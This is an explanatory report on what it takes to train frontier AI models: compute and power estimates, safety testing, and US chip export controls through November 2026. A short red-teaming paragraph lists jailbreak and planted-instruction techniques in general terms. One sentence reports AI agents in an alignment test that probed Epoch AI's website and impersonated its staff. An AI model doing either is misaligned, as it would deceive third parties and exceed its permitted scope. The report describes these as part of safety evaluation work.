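# How export controls, electricity and access to computing power shape where frontier AI models are trained, and how safely

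## What training a frontier model requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on frontier models or cheaper related models. Few companies can make a frontier model, because it takes hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, about as much electricity as a city, and the legal right to use both. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, new data centres in some countries wait years for power, and several governments impose obligations on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Where companies train their models has therefore become a government concern. Experts disagree about whether chip controls slow rivals down, whether power shortages or regulation push training abroad, and whether competition leads developers to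 test their models less.

### What happens in a training run

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, software runs the model on a stretch of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then compares the prediction with the actual token. It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. This process is repeated over trillions of tokens. Each round of adjustments builds on the one before, so thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, and developers usually put them at one site with very fast links.

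"Compute" means the computing power a developer has, or the total number of calculations a task takes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to produce the guess and four to work out the correction. A model with two trillion weights that trains on 80 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^27 operations.

More compute allows developers to train a larger model, use more text, or both. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Models with lower error have tended to be better at coding, mathematics and most other things, but nobody can derive from this observed pattern which skill will appear when. Returns also diminish, so each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the compute. Even so, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware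 and models, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. Better methods also improve performance, and a well-designed model can beat an older one that used more compute.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It takes about two operations per weight per token, since the weights aren't being adjusted. One user's request doesn't depend on another's, so a company can spread the work over many sites, but the work continues for as long as the model is in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

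Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, and its hardware needs fall between those of pretraining and inference. The model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. This stage should therefore be easier to split between sites than pretraining, and it benefits more from chips with plenty of memory.

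### A worked example

One example is a training run of 10^27 operations that lasts 100 days on Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip used as the standard unit in this field.

- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs 1.16 × 10^20 operations per second.
- An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the developer needs about 290,000 of them.
- At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, cooling included, they draw about 410 megawatts.

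The assumed size of the training run is realistic. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about the 10^27-operation mark in September 2025, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about half that size. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about every five months, so somebody has probably passed 10^27 by now, though developers often don't disclose the figure.

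The speed is also reasonable. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the example assumes that chips do useful work 40% of the time and spend the rest waiting for memory, other chips or repairs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so a run that could do nearly all its arithmetic in 8 bits would need about half the chips.

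The power figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 is too low. MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists the chip's own rating as 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to cover the processors, switches and storage around each chip, which gives 1.27 kilowatts, and then by a factor for cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. The result is 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts per H100, or 440 to 520 megawatts for the run. A cruder Epoch AI method, which multiplies the chip's rating by 2.5, gives 1.75 kilowatts. A figure of 1.4 kilowatts would require cooling and other overhead to add only 10%.

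Few developers would use H100s for such a run today. To compare chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts before cooling, or 0.81 kilowatts each. At the other end, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese site with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's Ascend chips on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Applied to the same run, with the same 40% assumption, these ratios give:

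| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent, before cooling | Megawatts for the run, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.27 | 440–520 |
| Abilene (mainly newer Nvidia chips) | 0.81 | 280–330 |
| Horinger (Huawei Ascend) | 2.10 | 730–850 |

Newer Nvidia chips cut the power needed by more than a third, while Huawei's raise it by about two thirds. The site figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The last two rows differ by more than that factor.

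The largest site by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. It could finish the run in 26 days if its owner used it for nothing else, while Horinger would need almost a year.

### Safety work in and around the run

A developer also has to test what the new model can do and whether it behaves as intended. Some of this testing happens during the training run, on saved copies of the partly trained model, and much of it happens between the end of training and release.

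Dangerous-capability tests measure the most harm the model could do if someone misused it. For example, testers check whether it can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, or find and exploit software flaws without help. They often use a version trained not to refuse, because a refusal would hide the ability. The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold.

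In red-teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, usually with its safeguards switched on. A tester picks a forbidden result, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and asks for it outright. If that fails, the tester may put the request in a story, split it into harmless-looking pieces over a long conversation, translate or encode it, or plant an instruction in a web page that the model will read during another task. Other AI models can generate thousands of such attacks. Specialists judge whether the answers would help someone cause harm, since a fluent recipe can still be wrong. The developer then retrains the model or adds a filter, and the testers start again.

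A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards. *Beyond Chips*, by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, recounts how the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, after concluding that their hacking abilities and a reported jailbreak could endanger national security.

Outside evaluators, from government institutes or independent groups, run their own tests, and they need access to a model before its release for those tests to be useful. The tests themselves can go wrong. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, reported that in October 2026, during a third-party test of models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend), AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data.

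Training a frontier model also requires keeping its weights secure. Two trillion weights at 16 bits each take up four terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run and can remove the safeguards with further training. Developers restrict staff access to the weights and monitor what leaves the data centre, and they also depend on whoever guards the building.

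Safety testing takes little compute. If testers have the two-trillion-weight model produce ten billion tokens, that takes 4 × 10^22 operations, or 1/25,000 of the training run's compute. Safety training and safety research take more because they repeat parts of training, and they use chips that the company's other experiments also need. Staffing is a tighter limit than compute because few people can judge a pathogen protocol or a novel cyberattack.

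Delay is probably the most expensive part of testing. The finished model earns nothing while testers work, although the developer can use the cluster to start the next run. If the compute used in a frontier run grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 14% every month that a model waits.

### Chips, power and permission

A developer who wants to carry out the run in the example must meet three conditions.

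Training a frontier model on 290,000 H100s for 100 days would take chips worth almost $10 billion at their release price of $34,000 each, not counting buildings or cabling. Money may not be enough, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips and three companies make most of the memory used with them. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute. Developers don't have to own their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the ones they use. A developer with half as many chips could train for 200 days instead, but its model would come out later, against rivals with newer chips and methods. Otherwise it would have to train a smaller model.

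Training a frontier model also requires enough electricity in the right place. A site that can supply 100 megawatts can't host a 500-megawatt run, however many chips its owner has bought. The developer can wait for more power, divide the run between sites, which slows training and takes more engineering, or train where power is available sooner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and about 42 in Germany, so a German developer that needs capacity quickly would do better to rent it in the United States.

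The last requirement is legal permission. The chips may need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given country or company, or for a given use. The building needs planning consent and a grid connection. Where the law covers remote access (using chips in another country over a network), renting chips may also need approval. A developer with money and electricity but no licence can look for chips to rent abroad, use less efficient domestic chips, or smuggle in restricted ones.

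The conditions also affect one another. On the figures above, a company that has to use Ascend chips instead of new Nvidia ones needs about two and a half times the electricity for the same training run, so the lack of an export licence matters less in a country with spare electricity.

### Home, host and market countries

A developer may need permission from the governments of its home country (where it has its headquarters), the host country (where the data centre is) and the market country (where it offers the model to users).

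Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where companies are headquartered and where activity takes place across the whole AI supply chain. They link Switzerland to nine positions in the chain through companies headquartered there, and to one through activity on its soil. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. They add that neither link alone establishes government control, which seems right, because authority over a company differs from authority over activity within a country's borders.

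A developer's home government can give orders to the company itself. The restriction on Anthropic's models, for example, bound an American developer and affected users abroad. A host government controls land, grid connections and physical access to the machines, and has to protect them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates. Governments can also set conditions for selling a model in their markets, wherever it was trained, as the European Union does in its AI Act.

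Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a model that it sells in Brazil. China is the home country, Malaysia the host and Brazil the market. The United States also has some control, because its export rules can still apply to the chips abroad. The data centre's owner may have a different home country from the company renting the chips. Even within one country, the owner and user often differ. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user.

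### Where the clusters are

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production data, puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips made in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18%, and attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips.

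*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count based on clusters rather than shipments, put the United States at around 75% of performance in March 2025 and China at around 15%. The difference between that 15% and the later 10% doesn't show that China's share fell, because the two methods differ too much. The Chinese totals are also the least certain of these figures. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using cluster data from Epoch AI, treated them as lower bounds because so little about Chinese facilities is public.

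Everyone else has little computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union's share was below 5% in 2025, and that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

Sites large enough for a frontier training run are even more concentrated. China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres built or under construction in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The four largest operating sites by power are all in the United States, and the fifth, at 473 megawatts, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Such rankings are incomplete because the site data in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

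Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located.

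## The rules on who may buy or rent advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its authority extends to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule puts the chips under US export law because TSMC uses American software and machinery to make them.

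A licence requirement isn't always a ban. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others with a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. It can open or close a market by revising its review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

### The first controls

The US government has sought tighter export controls since 2018 to keep its lead in advanced chips and slow China's progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The rules that matter most for AI training began on 7 October 2022. According to a later BIS summary, they covered advanced chips, computers containing them, certain chip-making equipment, and some activities of American citizens and companies.

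The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower links, and legally sold it in China. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for links and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its TPP is the same at 8 bits because it does twice as many operations per second. The 2023 rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker ones.

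BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also changed which buyers the controls covered. Before it took effect on 17 November 2023, a Chinese company could have its Singapore subsidiary buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore, because the chips weren't going to China. From that date, the seller needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China). BIS also began to require licences for shipments to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because chips might pass through them to China.

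The 2023 rule did not cover renting. The same Singapore subsidiary now needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean cloud company.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. Its TPP of about 2,400 made it weak for pretraining, but it had plenty of fast memory, so it was quite good for inference. The US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue.

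### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Close allies in the first tier could buy chips almost freely. Most of the world was in the second tier, where strict caps limited each country's chip imports, though companies that cut their supply-chain ties with China and met security standards could get more. The third tier, which included China, got none.

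CSIS reads the caps as an admission that the United States can't police every data centre. If fewer spare chips are in circulation, fewer can leak to China, even when nobody checks where each one ends up. The caps restricted countries that had done nothing wrong, and both they and the chip industry objected.

The rule also applied export controls to models themselves for the first time. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the US law firm Perkins Coie, explains that a company needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The model in the worked example, at 10^27 operations, would have been at ten times this threshold. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt.

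Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

It then took 18 months to do so. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out, after the GAO examined the announcement, that the rule remained law in the meantime because a press release can't repeal a regulation. Companies had to decide for themselves whether to take the legal risk, and many evidently did. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, found that the delay allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

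### Permission to sell the H200

In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls on sales to China itself. BIS (2026) moved license applications for some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads and writes memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

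The limits appear to have been set to fit those two products. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, for a TPP of about 15,800, but has more and faster memory, which helps with inference and reinforcement learning. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well over the limit, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

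An applicant has to satisfy several conditions before BIS will consider the sale case by case:

- The seller may ship to China no more than half as much of a given chip, measured in TPP, as it ships to customers in the United States.
- Production for China may not take manufacturing capacity away from American orders.
- The chips may not go to military users or uses.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties can't use the chips over a network.
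- An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export, to confirm that the chips are what the application describes.
- The applicant must list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are.

Because of the laboratory condition, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The government can then collect a 25% tariff on them, which is how it takes the share of H200 revenue that President Trump announced in December 2025. None of the conditions concerns how safely the buyer develops its models.

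The Chinese government also restricts purchases of these chips. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove any foreign chips already installed if the centre was less than 30% complete. When the United States approved the H200, Chinese customs officers told import agents that the chip couldn't enter the country, and officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later the same month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for three large internet companies. Beijing seems to want its leading developers to have enough Nvidia chips to stay competitive, but not so many that Huawei and other domestic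 chipmakers lose their customers.

An H200 sale therefore needed approval from both governments. Nvidia has since halted H200 sales to China. The January policy remains in the regulations, but it is a poor indicator of how many chips Chinese companies can get.

### The May 2026 guidance

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had cast doubt on the older controls. The 2023 licence requirement for companies based in China was originally in its own section of the regulations. The Diffusion Rule moved the part that covered the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied to those chips. If it didn't, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could once again buy any Nvidia chip without a licence.

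BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, rejected that reading. BIS said the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States. It added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using chips they already had until further notice. The guidance created no new obligation, and it came a year after the announcement that caused the confusion. Like the 2023 rule, it covered sales but not renting.

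### The rule of November 2026

Renting had long been outside the controls. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion from January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network isn't an export. BIS reasoned that the customer receives the results of a calculation, while the machine, its software and its technical details stay where they are. It confirmed the opinion in 2014. This mostly concerned ordinary cloud services in 2009, but by 2026 it meant that a Chinese developer could train a model on chips that it couldn't legally buy.

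BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and BIS can revise it after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it didn't write. The rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Megaspeed is under scrutiny for possible chip diversion to China and says it complies with the law.

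**Licences for renting to Chinese companies.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

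The 2009 opinion still stands in a narrower form. Renting out a chip isn't an export, so the new requirement applies to the delivery of the chip or to a later change in how its holder uses it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, stresses that a change of use counts even if the data centre had nothing to do with the original sale. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers, and a Chinese developer asks to rent 1,000 of them in 2027. The operator would need a US licence before agreeing, even though no chips would be moved or sold.

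A controlled chip also stays controlled when it is built into a foreign-made product, such as a server assembled outside the US. US export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply to products containing these chips.

**Existing services.** A data centre that provided significant computing power to such companies before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". This seems to threaten the operator's supply of new chips rather than make the continued service itself an offence. BIS also took positions on whether some earlier arrangements of this kind had been legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those positions contestable.

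The licence requirement for renting doesn't cover recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. A Chinese video company can therefore keep using chips in Malaysia to rank its clips. The same chips could train a language model, so the exemption only works if the operator knows what its customer is running.

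Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the country-based requirements from 2023.

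Exporters who file reports, which Stan describes as monthly, don't need this country licence for chips going to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in the five countries. They still can't rent freely to Chinese developers, because renting has a separate licence requirement that also applies to American operators abroad.

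Commerce also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond by restricting imports, requiring more licences, lowering the country's status in the export control system, or adding companies to the Entity List, the department's trade blacklist.

**Chip designers.** A Chinese company could also have its own AI chips made abroad, perhaps through a design firm in a third country. Factories that make or package advanced chips already had to presume that a design was a controlled data-centre chip unless they had specific grounds not to. The new rule removes some of those grounds when the designer is in a country to which exports of these chips need a licence.

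BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. A US company no longer needs a licence under that control to copy a closed frontier model to its servers abroad, however much compute went into training it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for companies that manufacture them.

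### How much computing power the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, which would draw a little over one megawatt with cooling. The newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so 300 of them reach the threshold, and they fit in little more than four racks.

This is tiny by frontier standards. In 100 days, 760 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10^24 useful operations, or 1/380 of the training run in the worked example. Even projects much smaller than that run use more computing capacity than 760 H100s provide. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP.

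A developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of many sites. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Sites used for one training run would probably meet that description. Inference can run at unlinked sites, so the rule should restrict training more reliably than inference, although BIS wrote it to cover both. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold's size and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments.

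The export rules also seem to leave a gap inside the United States. They apply when a chip leaves the country or when its user or use changes abroad, so as worded they don't appear to require a licence when a Chinese company rents chips located in Virginia.

### From the chip's location to its user

The controls were first based on where a chip was going. BIS added the buyer as a criterion in 2023 and the user in 2026. The table shows when a licence was needed in practice, so it leaves out the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

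| Transaction | Oct 2022 to Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 to Nov 2026 | Since 19 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company buys 1,000 H100s for a site in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its subsidiary buys 1,000 H100s for a site in Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| It rents 1,000 H100s from a Japanese company in Japan | No | No | Yes |
| It rents 500 H100s there, at a site not linked to others | No | No | No |
| Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s for local customers | No | No | Yes |
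| US company buys 1,000 H100s for the same customers in Malaysia | No | No | No, with reports |

The Malaysian rows show that BIS still uses location as a rough guide to risk when it doubts it can identify the user.

Controls on users are also harder to enforce than controls on shipments. A rental moves no chips across a border for customs officers to count, and the customer may be a shell company that a Chinese parent owns through several other companies. BIS therefore expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted by AsiaOne, nonetheless expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting any single company would.

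### Bills in Congress

All of these controls are regulations, which an administration can loosen as quickly as it tightened them. Three bills would write parts of the policy into law.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access. BIS could then regulate rentals directly, rather than through the delivery or use of the chip, and could probably close the gap for data centres in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

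The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. Its supporters were reacting to the H200 decision. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. This would help mainly against smuggling and do little about remote rental, since a rented chip stays where its owner declared it to be.

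Published accounts disagree about which of these bills have "passed". The word can mean approval by a committee, by one chamber or by both. The House had also passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it lapsed without a Senate vote. All three bills were still pending in early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will have to start again.

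## The case for denying chips to China

The most developed case for keeping advanced chips from China comes from four sources. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Anthropic itself; Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations; and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Much of what they write concerns military power and markets. There is also a safety argument, which Amodei makes most fully. It has five steps:

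1. More compute produces more capable models.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips.
3. Denying those chips to China therefore keeps American developers ahead.
4. A developer with a lead can afford to slow down and test its models.
5. When there are fewer developers at the frontier, governments can more easily regulate them or bind them by agreement.

Readers can check the claims about compute and supply against data on chips and models. Whether denying China chips preserves a US lead is partly an empirical question too, but it also depends on how well the United States enforces its rules and how China responds. The claims about testing and regulation are predictions about what companies and governments would do with a lead, and measuring the chip gap cannot confirm them.

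### Why chips would decide who leads

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at a lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei rejected the conclusion many people drew from this, that chips mattered less than they had thought. Suppose a $1 million training run produces a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million run 40%, and a $100 million run 60%. A method that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, but companies then spend as much as before, or more, on a better model. Since American and Chinese developers will both use DeepSeek's methods, the side with more chips still has the advantage. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips, and called well-enforced export controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting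 millions of chips".

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, adds that better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need many experiments to find them. A lead in chips should therefore grow into a lead in methods, and do so faster as AI does more of the research.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that hardware is the only American advantage in AI, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. Some Chinese developers are also pessimistic. Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, gave at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, according to House committee testimony published by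 FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Developers who want to buy Nvidia chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but they also have a reason not to tell investors that they are losing.

American policy could greatly affect the gap. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, which has half the performance of its flagship chip. IFP argues that such sales wouldn't deprive Huawei of customers, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and Beijing can reserve part of the market for it. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (December 2025) makes a similar case against selling the H200. IFP also wants to stop exports of the lithography machines that China needs to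 make its own advanced chips, hoping to preserve the American lead in the long term.

Smuggling is a problem for this part of the argument. Amodei wrote that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that $10 billion of trade is very hard to hide, though $1 billion can be hidden. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony that strongly supports the controls, cites a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. At the H100's release price, those would be worth about $22 billion, though newer chips cost less for the same computing power. Supporters respond that this calls for better enforcement. That may be right, but forecasting the size of the future lead then requires forecasting enforcement as well as chips.

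The argument also depends on timing. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei conceded that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he didn't think this mattered much because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that if very powerful AI is further off, the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of a huge market and let Chinese chips take their place. Events since the interview favour Amodei's timing. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own.

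### How a lead could buy time

Amodei's safety argument starts from the premise that if the United States and China are level at every stage, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither can stop without falling behind. American opponents of AI regulation say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument is "absolutely correct", so he wants to change the conditions that make it correct.

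A country has more time for caution if it stays ahead by holding its rival back than if it does so by speeding up. With a two-year lead, Amodei said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making the models safe. He returned to the idea in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes denying chips to autocracies as a way to give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully.

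A six-month delay would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months if the rival didn't speed up. The actual lead is shorter. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, McGuire put it at eight months, so the same delay would leave two. He thinks much tighter controls could widen the lead to 18 or 24 months, and Anthropic gives a range of 12 to 24. A company that added six months of testing to each new model would use up even a 24-month lead in four models, unless the controls kept widening it.

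I think the weakest point in the argument as usually stated is that individual companies decide whether to use the country's lead over China to delay a model. Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier in early 2025, and chip controls on China don't hold any of them back. A company that waited six months could lose its customers to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up.

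Amodei answers that Congress can put all the American companies under the same law, so each knows that the others must take the same precautions. He sees no equivalent between the United States and China, which he says are in "Hobbesian international anarchy". A lead therefore gives developers time for safety mainly by letting the United States regulate them with less risk of falling behind China, and the prediction that they will slow down assumes that governments will make them.

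### Whether a lead helps to reach an agreement with China

McGuire thinks a lead would also help with international regulation. In his account, China uses talks on AI safety to seek access to American technology. At the 2024 talks between the two governments, the United States sent technical experts, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He argues that Beijing has little reason to accept limits as long as it thinks it can catch up. If it saw a wide and growing gap, and considered American AI a threat, it might accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the United States. It would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating. McGuire therefore recommends "maximum pressure" on chips first, with talks limited to safety.

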